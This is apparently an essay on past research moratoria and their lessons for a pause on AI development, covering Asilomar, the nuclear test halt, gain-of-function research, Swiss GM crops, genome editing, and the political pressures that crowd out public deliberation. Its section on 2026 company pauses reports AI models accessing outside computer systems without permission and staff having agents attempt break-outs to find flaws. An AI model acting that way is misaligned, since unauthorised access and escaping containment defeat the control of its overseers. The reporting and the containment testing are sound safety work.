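The organisers deliberately left ethics off the agenda. Katja Grace, who has studied the meeting, describes its task as designing safety guidelines, which included evaluating the existing moratorium. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later explained that they had too little time and that such uses seemed too speculative in 1975. A few months after the meeting, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and so had made public policy in private.

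Berg had good reasons to leave some questions out of a four-day meeting. If the participants had also tried to settle whether people should redesign human beings, they might have agreed on nothing. But nobody had arranged another meeting for those questions. A US presidential commission took up the ethics of human genetic engineering in *Splicing Life* in 1982, seven years after the research had resumed. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly using genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

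Most of the public argument also came after the halt. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, legislators wanted to control the research, activists and even some scientists wanted to ban it, and journalists asked Berg and his colleagues more about ethics than biology. By 1977, the controversy left Berg hardly any time for his own work. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, now called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a national commission like those that regulated atomic energy. He postponed action on it in September 1977, shortly before NIH's advisers began to relax the rules, and the legislation died in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return to Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

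Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did ask ordinary people. In July 1976, its city council halted the riskier experiments within city limits and appointed a board of residents who were not specialists in the field to study them. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months and unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council agreed the next month. The board worked much like a modern citizens' assembly, except that the city appointed its members instead of choosing them by lottery. Its task was again limited to public health and safety.

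### The nuclear test moratorium

From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested no nuclear weapons. They stopped so that diplomats in Geneva could negotiate a permanent ban, at a time when people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. No inspectors verified the halt, and any of the three governments could end it at will. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

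The deliberation was diplomatic and technical. American negotiators in particular wanted to know whether the other side could pass off an underground explosion as an earthquake. New data during the talks suggested that small tests would be harder to detect than experts had thought in 1958. In response, the US government funded extensive earthquake research, and the resulting worldwide network of seismographs later helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

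Both sides made concessions in the test-ban talks. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1959 the United States and Britain stopped insisting that a test ban be part of a wider disarmament agreement, and the Soviet Union accepted ten Western technical proposals. But in 1960, Soviet negotiators offered three on-site inspections a year when the Americans wanted about twenty, and they never agreed on a number.

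Military officials wanted to resume nuclear testing. When President Eisenhower extended his one-year suspension of American tests by two months, he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which were uneasy because the halt held back research on compact weapons with less fallout, Time reported in 1959. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that under President Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered national security, while Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings about abandoning it. By July 1961, the American public approved of testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

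The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests in the next three months, and an official list that Russia published in the 1990s has 59 for the year. A series that large takes a long time to prepare, so the Soviet military had evidently used part of the halt to prepare for it. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962. Countries carried out 116 nuclear tests in 1958, the last year before the halt took full effect, and 178 in 1962, more than in any other year.

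The negotiations still led to a treaty, which the three governments signed in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute in Washington, attributes both the end of the moratorium and the treaty's limited scope to pressures for testing on both sides. Years of technical discussion probably made the treaty easier to draft, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet leaders into wanting an agreement.

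The rush of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 lends some support to Matthew Barnett's worry that AI could leap forward suddenly once a pause ends. If that happened, the pause would have given people more time to think before the leap but would leave them less time to correct mistakes after it.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. They may help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, but a modified virus could also escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review the rules.

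The US government began a longer moratorium on 17 October 2014. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Discover magazine reports that 21 studies lost funding. NIH later exempted about half of them. The government did not prohibit privately funded work.

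This pause is unusual because its end depended on a deliberative process. The journalist Talha Burki quotes NIH's promise to keep it in force "until a robust and broad deliberative process is completed" and has led the government to adopt a new policy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expected the process to be limited in time and to engage the life sciences community. The main deliberating body was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who advise the government.

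The board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and a separate paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public symposia, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The ethics paper, by the philosopher Michael Selgelid, examined how decision-makers might weigh a small chance of a pandemic against possible medical benefits, and how to share the risks and benefits fairly. The people running the process recognised that these were questions of values, and they did far more ethical work than the organisers at Asilomar had planned.

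The board finished its recommendations in mid-2016, about 20 months after the pause began. The government took another 18 months to adopt a review procedure, and NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. A fixed two-year pause would therefore have ended after the board's thorough report but before the government's decision. Officials would also need part of an AI pause to turn its conclusions into rules, which would leave less time for deliberation.

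The new procedure required officials to judge whether an experiment was ethically justifiable as well as safe enough. But HHS lists only four projects that its reviewers considered, and two dated from before the pause. Burki found that scientists were still divided over the benefits and risks when the pause ended. The process produced a useful rule that people could follow while they disagreed, but Ord asks for much deeper agreement before irreversible steps.

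The rule did not last long either. In 2024 the government published a replacement, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had written another policy. NIH asked researchers to identify projects that might be affected, and its staff flagged more than 40. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The order included no plan for a public process like the one from 2014 to 2016.

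### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

The Swiss halt on growing genetically modified (GM) crops is the best example of a long moratorium in a democracy. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters and a majority in every canton approved a five-year ban on growing these crops commercially. Scientists could still run field trials, and shops could sell approved GM food. Supporters wanted to protect farming and the environment while people learned more about the technology.

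The government used the time to fund research through a national programme, which had a budget of 12 million francs and supported about 30 projects between 2007 and 2012. Their subjects ranged from soil organisms to farm economics and what consumers would buy. For example, researchers grew wheat with added resistance to mildew near Zurich and beside Lake Geneva. Protesters destroyed part of the Zurich trial in 2008. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later found that for every franc spent on research at these trials, another 78 centimes went on security.

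The programme's final report found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification itself. According to the report, the economic benefits for Swiss farmers would probably be small, and farmers could grow GM and conventional crops in the same country if they followed suitable rules. Parliament had already extended the ban once, partly to wait for these results. It extended the ban again in 2012 and has done so three more times since. The latest extension runs to the end of 2030, so a halt originally limited to five years is due to last 25.

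Supporters of GM crops can reasonably complain that parliament asked scientists a question and ignored the answer. But many Swiss opponents objected because they disliked industrial farming, wanted Swiss food to have a natural image, or distrusted the companies that sell GM seed. Evidence that the crops are safe does not refute these reasons. The trouble was that nobody had decided what finding would end the ban, or how to settle the remaining disagreement if the crops turned out to be safe.

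Switzerland did have a body that could discuss values, a national ethics committee. The constitution requires respect for the dignity of living beings, and in 2008 the committee tried to work out what this means for plants. All its members thought it was wrong to harm plants arbitrarily. A majority had no objection in principle to genetically modifying them, as long as they kept their ability to reproduce and adapt. The report is one of the few official attempts in any of these cases to examine a moral question from the beginning, though journalists abroad made fun of it. It had little visible effect on later votes in parliament.

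Matthew Barnett fears a similar pattern for AI, with governments repeatedly extending a temporary halt. The Swiss case partly supports him. But each extension was a public decision that voters could challenge by petition, and the ban required no police state. It was also much easier to maintain than an AI pause would be. A farmer cannot easily hide a field of maize, and Switzerland lost little by waiting, since it could import food and let other countries develop the seeds. In 2025, the government proposed a separate law that would permit some crops made with newer gene-editing methods, so the long halt has not stopped it from considering the technology.

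### Moratoria meant for moral debate

In July 2002, the US President's Council on Bioethics, led by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, proposed a moratorium openly meant for moral debate. The council wanted a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. On cloning embryos for medical research, ten members recommended a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. Supporters of the moratorium said it would give the public time to debate whether to cross an important moral boundary, and give scientists time to find out whether other kinds of stem cell could serve the same purpose.

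Their opponents replied that people could debate while research continued under proper rules, and that the delay might harm patients. Some members who voted for the moratorium would have preferred a permanent ban, so it was easy to suspect that the debate was a way of postponing defeat. People could suspect the same of a reflective AI pause, since many of its supporters already know what result they want. Congress never enacted the proposal, so nobody found out how Americans would have used the four years.

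Scientists went further with heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit, and made public agreement a condition. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until researchers had dealt with the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They had no power to enforce this. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

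The summit's organisers did not define the consensus or create a body to determine whether it existed. In 2017, a report from the US National Academies replaced the idea with a weaker requirement for continuing public participation. In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a fixed halt of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. They brought back the condition of broad societal consensus within the country, which they said meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority. They left national authorities to judge when it had been reached, so a government that wanted to go ahead could itself decide that the condition had been met.

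Some organisers have tried to find out what informed citizens think:

- An Australian citizens' jury on genome editing met for four days in 2021.
- In 2022, a British jury of 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions also met for four days. Most of them wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions.
- In 2020, a group of researchers led by the political theorist John Dryzek proposed a global citizens' assembly on the subject with at least 100 members. It does not appear to have met.

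These were useful experiments, but juries of this size could not establish a society's consensus, and the British one was deliberately unrepresentative. Academies and the World Health Organization also produced several long reports. In 2023, the organisers of a third summit repeated that heritable editing was unacceptable for the time being and that public discussion was still important. In 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, a San Francisco start-up raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

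More than a decade after the summit, most of the organised effort has gone into expert reports. The outcome may be a mild success, since many countries prohibit the technique and very few people have tried to use it. But the record is discouraging for anyone who would end an AI pause only when the public agrees. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in", and its signatories too have named nobody to organise the discussion or judge its result.

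### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work several times in 2026. The summer and September pauses followed incidents in which AI models accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) for events up to August. Its autumn entries come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives rewards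 for success.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Rebuilt the system and its review process; flagged over 10% of environments for repair |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests on unreleased models | Several weeks; some environments were still closed on 31 August | Built automatic monitors and stronger barriers around tests |
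| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited longer | Searched research systems for weaknesses and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Had AI agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Moved over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |

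None of these was a full frontier pause, because other work continued. OpenAI kept running smaller training experiments in August, and Anthropic kept doing smaller research projects during its November delay, which will let it make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, the month when pretraining would have begun. That same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

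In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that risk prevention could keep up with the models, and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Most of the work that followed was engineering. Earlier, in the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members went back to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

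The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in September, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the problems in its own systems and informed the software's maintainers. It has since kept frontier models off the live internet during training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even an 11-day pause can therefore produce lasting improvements when staff know what they are looking for.

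The companies' own staff did nearly all the deliberating. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot earlier in the year and found several further weaknesses. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Neither company describes asking the public or anyone else what advanced AI should be for.

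Alignment research involves value judgments about honesty, obedience and harm, but an engineer who stops a model from cheating on its tasks can take it for granted that cheating is bad. A long reflection would address questions on which people disagree, such as whether humanity should create digital minds or give AI systems authority over its future. Better alignment would help people carry out their answers, but alignment research could go well without anyone having asked those questions.

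These pauses also show how much competition limits a voluntary halt. The November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet six weeks is a small part of a year. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92.

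The exit conditions are more specific than the one in the 2023 open letter. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But each company still decides when it has met its own conditions, and all of these conditions are about safety.

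### Comparing the cases

The table covers one proposal that never became law as well as the actual halts.

| Case | What stopped | Length | Stated purpose | Who deliberated | What the time produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | All tests by three powers | 34 months | Negotiating a permanent ban | Diplomats and scientists | Better detection and groundwork for a partial ban |
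| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The riskiest gene-splicing experiments | 7 months | Assessing hazards | Mostly American biologists | Safety rules |
| Cloning for research, 2002 | Nothing; Congress did not act | Four years proposed | Public moral debate and more evidence | The council itself | A report on the ethics |
| Swiss GM crops, from 2005 | Commercial growing | 21 years so far | Caution and more knowledge | Voters, parliament and researchers | Evidence of safety and five extensions |
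| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New US government funding | 38 months | A new policy after deliberation | Expert advisers, with public meetings | A review procedure |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Clinical use, by declaration and many national laws | 11 years so far | Safety and broad societal consensus | Academies, ethicists and a few small juries | Reports, with no test of consensus |
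| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Parts of training, testing and release | 11 days to several weeks each | Security and alignment | Company staff and some outside reviewers | Stronger technical safeguards |

Earlier moratoria mostly produced what their organisers had planned. Organisers who wanted safety rules got them, and the gain-of-function process of 2014 to 2016 included work on ethics because its organisers had commissioned someone to do it. This is some evidence that reflection won't begin by itself once development stops. The gain-of-function organisers also did more organised ethical work in 20 months than the sponsors of the genome editing condition have arranged in more than ten years, which suggests that money, staff and a named body matter more than a long halt.

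But these are only a few cases, chosen because they are famous or resemble an AI pause, and others might support a more hopeful conclusion. In January 2000, the governor of Illinois, George Ryan, halted executions because the state's courts had sentenced innocent people to death. A commission studied the system for two years and recommended 85 changes, and Illinois abolished the death penalty in 2011. The halt's stated purpose was to prevent wrongful executions, yet it helped bring about a much larger moral change. That change took eleven years and a great deal of work by campaigners, journalists and defence lawyers.

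It is also hard to tell what would have happened without each halt. Biologists might have written good safety rules while they kept working, and the nuclear powers might have signed the 1963 treaty without ever suspending their tests. Most halts concerned one technique or one industry, and people outside it could carry on as usual. An AI pause would affect companies, armies and governments worldwide, so agreement would probably be harder to reach and public interest much greater.

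None of the organisers asked what humanity as a whole should value, so their failure to answer that question is weak evidence that people couldn't make progress on it during a pause. A fairer test would be a halt in which a well-funded public body began work on the first day and nobody could resume until decision-makers had responded to its conclusions. The gain-of-function pause came closest to this, but it addressed a much narrower question and its organisers relied mainly on experts.

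## Which political pressures would crowd out deliberation, and what could protect it?

Even if a public body began work on the first day of a pause, ordinary politics would continue around it. In an exchange quoted under MichaelA's post, Arden Koehler asked Ord whether a long reflection would just look like politics. Ord replied that it would have to achieve more than a truce based on who holds power today. One way to apply his standard is to count a conclusion as a truce if the same arguments would have led to a different one had the losing side been richer or closer to the government.

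MacAskill largely avoids this problem by assuming better conditions. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *William MacAskill*, he places the long reflection in a post-scarcity era, when people no longer have today's urgent problems. Fridman then asks whether people who behave as they do on Twitter can reflect productively. Reflection would be even harder during a pause, because governments would probably impose one only when urgent problems were at their worst.

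### Rivals gain by breaking ranks

Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that participants in a long reflection would have a selfish reason to break it. A group might value being first to explore the galaxy more than the safety of waiting. He compares this to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could. A government could reason the same way about superintelligence during a pause.

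The table gives invented payoffs for one of two rival powers. Higher numbers are better. An ambitious power thinks winning the race would be worth the danger. A cautious power would rather nobody raced but still fears being left behind.

| Outcome | Payoff to an ambitious power | Payoff to a cautious power |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers keep the pause | 3 | 4 |
| It breaks the pause alone | 5 | 3 |
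| Its rival breaks the pause alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both powers break the pause | 1 | 1 |

An ambitious power does better by breaking the pause whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the pause, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Two ambitious powers will therefore both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by keeping the pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A cautious power's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps the pause, keeping it is worth 4*p* and breaking it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so a cautious power should keep the pause when *p* is above one half.

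Stocker adds that the more likely somebody is to break the reflection, the less anyone gains by waiting for it to finish, which makes breaking it even more attractive. He concludes that everybody would know the chance of completing it was zero. His conclusion is right for two ambitious powers but too strong for two cautious ones. They could keep a pause going as long as each was more than 50% confident that the other would keep to it, though one alarming intelligence report might end it.

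Inspections can make an ambitious power behave more like a cautious one. Suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a violation early enough for the rival to resume too, which cuts the violator's payoff from 5 to 1. Breaking the pause while the rival keeps it is then worth 5 − 4*d*, which is less than the 3 from keeping the pause if *d* is above one half. In this model, the two powers need only inspectors who succeed more than half the time, whereas Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from acting in their own interest. The model is optimistic, however, because it treats each power as a single decision-maker who knows how the other values each outcome.

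Another of Stocker's objections mostly doesn't apply to a short pause. He asks how 500 generations could sacrifice their own interests for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. In a two-year pause, nearly everyone who waited would live to see the result. But Stocker also predicts that, unless people lived much longer, they could sustain only a brief reflection before doing what they were going to do anyway, and a two-year pause could easily turn out that way.

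Fear that the pause would collapse could also spoil the discussion even while the pause held. A government that publicly concluded that nobody should ever build superintelligence would be telling its rival that it no longer planned to compete. It would therefore have a reason to keep its conclusions vague, and the rival would have a reason to treat whatever it did announce as a tactic.

### Urgent work comes first

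Urgent work can crowd out deliberation even when nobody opposes deliberating. During a pause, officials would need to stop thieves from stealing AI models, limit attacks that use existing systems and help people who had lost their jobs. These tasks have deadlines, and people would complain if officials missed them. Because nothing forces officials to discuss what advanced AI should be for by a particular date, a committee could reasonably postpone the question at each weekly meeting and still not have discussed it after two years.

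Broad concern about AI can also turn into a narrower, more practical concern. In the November 2026 US midterms, 56% of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. But the campaign was largely about data centres. Candidates and outside groups spent $173 million on general election advertisements about them, almost all negative, and voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres.

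Data centres are a sensible subject for local politics because they affect electricity prices and a town can refuse to have one. Many voters may also have cared about whether humanity should build superintelligence, but no town can decide that, and the elections gave voters a direct way to act only on data centres. Public interest in AI during a pause might similarly produce a lot of politics and very little discussion of what AI is ultimately for.

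### Campaigns over when to resume

Companies that lost money during a pause would have a strong reason to campaign to end it early. A month's delay might cost a large AI company billions of dollars, while few citizens would notice what they gained from another month of public discussion. The company would therefore be much more willing than citizens to pay for lobbyists and advertisements.

The sums needed are small for the industry. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports pro-AI candidates, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. $100 million is about 0.12% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic alone raised when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The four-day global assembly of 1,000 people described earlier would cost about $4 million, so the money spent on data centre advertisements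 would pay for 43 such assemblies.

The AI industry's political spending achieved little in 2026. International Business Times reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered in the general election, while committees concerned with AI safety did well. Money from the industry also went to both sides. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, which wants more regulation, and OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future.

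Money may be more useful in less visible disputes. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that businesses are most likely to get their way when an issue is technical and few voters are watching. Unlike a national election, the choice of experts for a review board or the wording of a safety test could fit that description, and either could determine when a pause ended.

Financial markets would add to the pressure. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the chipmaker Nvidia 9.3% on the Thursday after the midterms. Investors were reacting to the prospect of more scrutiny, though some analysts thought the elections had only added to existing concerns. A pause could make share prices fall much further. Millions of people whose pensions depend on technology shares would then have a reason to want the pause to end, even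 if no company lobbied them.

Other interests would favour a longer pause. A leading company might welcome one that kept its rivals behind, and a lagging country might want time to catch up. Either could fund philosophers who sincerely believed that humanity should wait. Their arguments might be good, but the public would hear them more often because they served a funder's interests.

### Attention fades once the alarm passes

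In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using the environmental movement as his main example. Experts worry about a problem for years before the public notices it. A dramatic event then alarms people, and for a while they are confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and many become discouraged or bored. Finally, another issue takes its place, and the problem moves into what Downs called a "twilight realm" of lesser attention.

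A successful pause could speed up this decline in public attention. Suppose an AI disaster persuaded governments to stop development, and the pause prevented another disaster. Voters would keep hearing about the pause's downsides but wouldn't see the disaster it had prevented. Any steady decline in attention would leave a deliberative body with a smaller audience for its conclusions than for its launch.

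The debate over social media is a discouraging precedent. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that the alarm after 2016 never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. Newton worries that the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in the midterms, could make the same mistake with AI.

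AI may not follow the cycle, however. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that most people don't suffer from directly, but AI could affect most people's work. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that NDTV cites, 84% of American voters saw AI as a threat to workers. If unemployment rose during a pause, AI would stay in the news, but people would probably discuss jobs far more than the long-term future.

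Downs also noticed that the organisations and programmes people create at the height of public concern often outlast that concern. A deliberative body would therefore be more likely to last if legislators founded it while voters were still alarmed.

### Political conditions in late 2026

The US government showed no sign of wanting a pause in late 2026. In September, two days after Amodei and other industry leaders asked for a slowdown, President Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also dismissed proposals for guardrails, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). At a news conference in November, he said that the United States was first in AI, China was second and there was "really no third place"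 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*). A leader who sees AI this way has payoffs close to those of the ambitious power.

The midterms gave Trump's opponents control of Congress, but he can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. An analyst quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expected two years of confrontation and gridlock. Shakeel Hashim of the AI policy newsletter Transformer was more hopeful. According to Newsroom America, he predicted that Congress would pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

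Such a bill might not make room for deliberation. Amodei has proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None includes a way to ask the public what it wants from AI. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. That raises a question of values on which people may reasonably disagree, but so far a company with a great deal to gain or lose has framed it.

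The United States and China had also begun diplomacy, agreeing in September to a dialogue about AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", without giving specifics. These contacts could build the trust that two cautious powers need. But their stated subject is safety, so they are poorly suited to discussing what humanity should value.

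The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside audits. Companies could comply fully without slowing down, and the accord gives the public no say in what they build.

Polls show widespread concern about AI but reveal little about what people would want a pause for. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans said that technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. In a survey of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until somebody had proved it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its figures deserve some caution. Neither result shows that people want time to reconsider their own values, and probably few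 have thought about it.

### The case that a pause would improve politics

Supporters of a pause can reply that it would remove the strongest pressure, which is the race. Without a pause, a company can hardly wait for a slow public process without falling behind. American companies lead each other by only a few months, and StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead that stopped for a year to hear from a citizens' assembly would end up nine months behind, but it would keep its lead if a binding pause stopped its rivals too.

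Governments also struggle to keep up with AI. Amodei complained in an earlier essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. A pause would give legislators time to catch up, but they would still act slowly.

The race also affects companies that want to be careful. Amodei thinks Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible practices attract customers and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that stays at the front to lead by example also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. If he is right, a company's good intentions are a weak substitute for a rule that binds every company.

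A pause might also leave useful institutions behind. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that within about ten years of the environmental movement's start, nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister. He took this as evidence that a new moral concern can become part of government within a generation. Koehler objected that climate change had kept getting worse even though more people cared about it, because the incentives against action were so strong. Ord granted that whether people act on their moral views is a separate challenge. He also doubted that the world's political processes would handle abstruse arguments about AI well.

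In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China is cautious, this could give it the confidence to slow down too. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This is a reasonable plan for safety, but it would make deliberation hard to organise, because nobody would know at the start whether the pause would last three months or ten years.

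The argument about the race is convincing for companies under a binding pause. It is weaker for states, which could secretly prepare to resume, as the Soviet Union did during the nuclear test moratorium. Ending the race would also do nothing about urgent work or fading attention. If people lose interest when there is no danger, a successful pause would make their attention fade faster. So a pause could let leaders act on a long public discussion, but somebody would still have to organise and protect that discussion.

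### What could protect deliberation?

One protection is to set up a deliberative body before the pause begins. Legislators could give it an endowment, a small permanent staff and a list of people willing to serve if chosen by lottery. It could then start at once, while the public was still paying attention. An endowment would be safer than an annual budget. Congress, for example, created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it and stopped funding it in 1995.

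The easiest way to capture such a body would be to control which question it considers and which witnesses it hears. To guard against this, opposing groups could each choose some of the witnesses, and members could vote to add subjects to the agenda. Lobbyists would also try to reach the members directly, perhaps with very persuasive AI systems. Courts sometimes isolate juries to prevent this, and the delegates who wrote the US constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. The body could also meet in private and publish its evidence and reasons afterwards, but people tend to distrust secret meetings. A government that controlled its own country's lottery could still choose reliable supporters, and outsiders would find it especially hard to check for this in China.

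The body would also need some leverage over governments. British ministers must respond to the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress report by a legal deadline. A similar duty would make a deliberative body harder to ignore, but a minister could satisfy it with a short, noncommittal reply. Legislators could strengthen the duty by requiring a public vote on each main recommendation.

One way to protect deliberation would be to copy the procedure the United States has used to close military bases. Members of Congress found it hard to agree on closures because each wanted to save the base in their own district. So Congress let an independent commission draw up a list, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole of it. A deliberative body's rules for resuming AI development could take effect the same way. But this power would make control of the body far more valuable, so companies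 and political parties would try harder to influence its members.

Regular renewal votes could keep attention on the pause and prevent it from continuing out of habit, but each vote also gives a well-funded campaign another chance to end it. For illustration, if a two-year pause had an 85% chance of surviving each vote, it would have a 61% chance of surviving three votes held six months apart, compared with 85% if there were only one vote, halfway through. People who want to protect a two-year discussion should therefore not ask for a vote every six months.

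The default matters at least as much as the number of votes. A divided legislature often passes nothing, so gridlock will end a pause that legislators must renew and prolong one that lasts until they repeal it. In the United States, the veto makes this difference larger, because a president could block a renewal in order to resume work or block a repeal in order to keep waiting.

The remaining protection is to make public deliberation part of the condition for ending the pause. The Statement on Superintelligence already calls for strong public buy-in, but supporters of the pause could say that the public was still not convinced, and opponents could produce a favourable poll. It would be easier to check whether the body had met for a stated number of days, published its findings and received an answer from the legislature. This would fall well short of Ord's standard because it would not require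 agreement, and a government could treat it as a formality.

Someone with nothing to gain from the answer should decide whether governments have met the condition. Anthropic is the judge of its own delay, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay was sincere, though it may well have been. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

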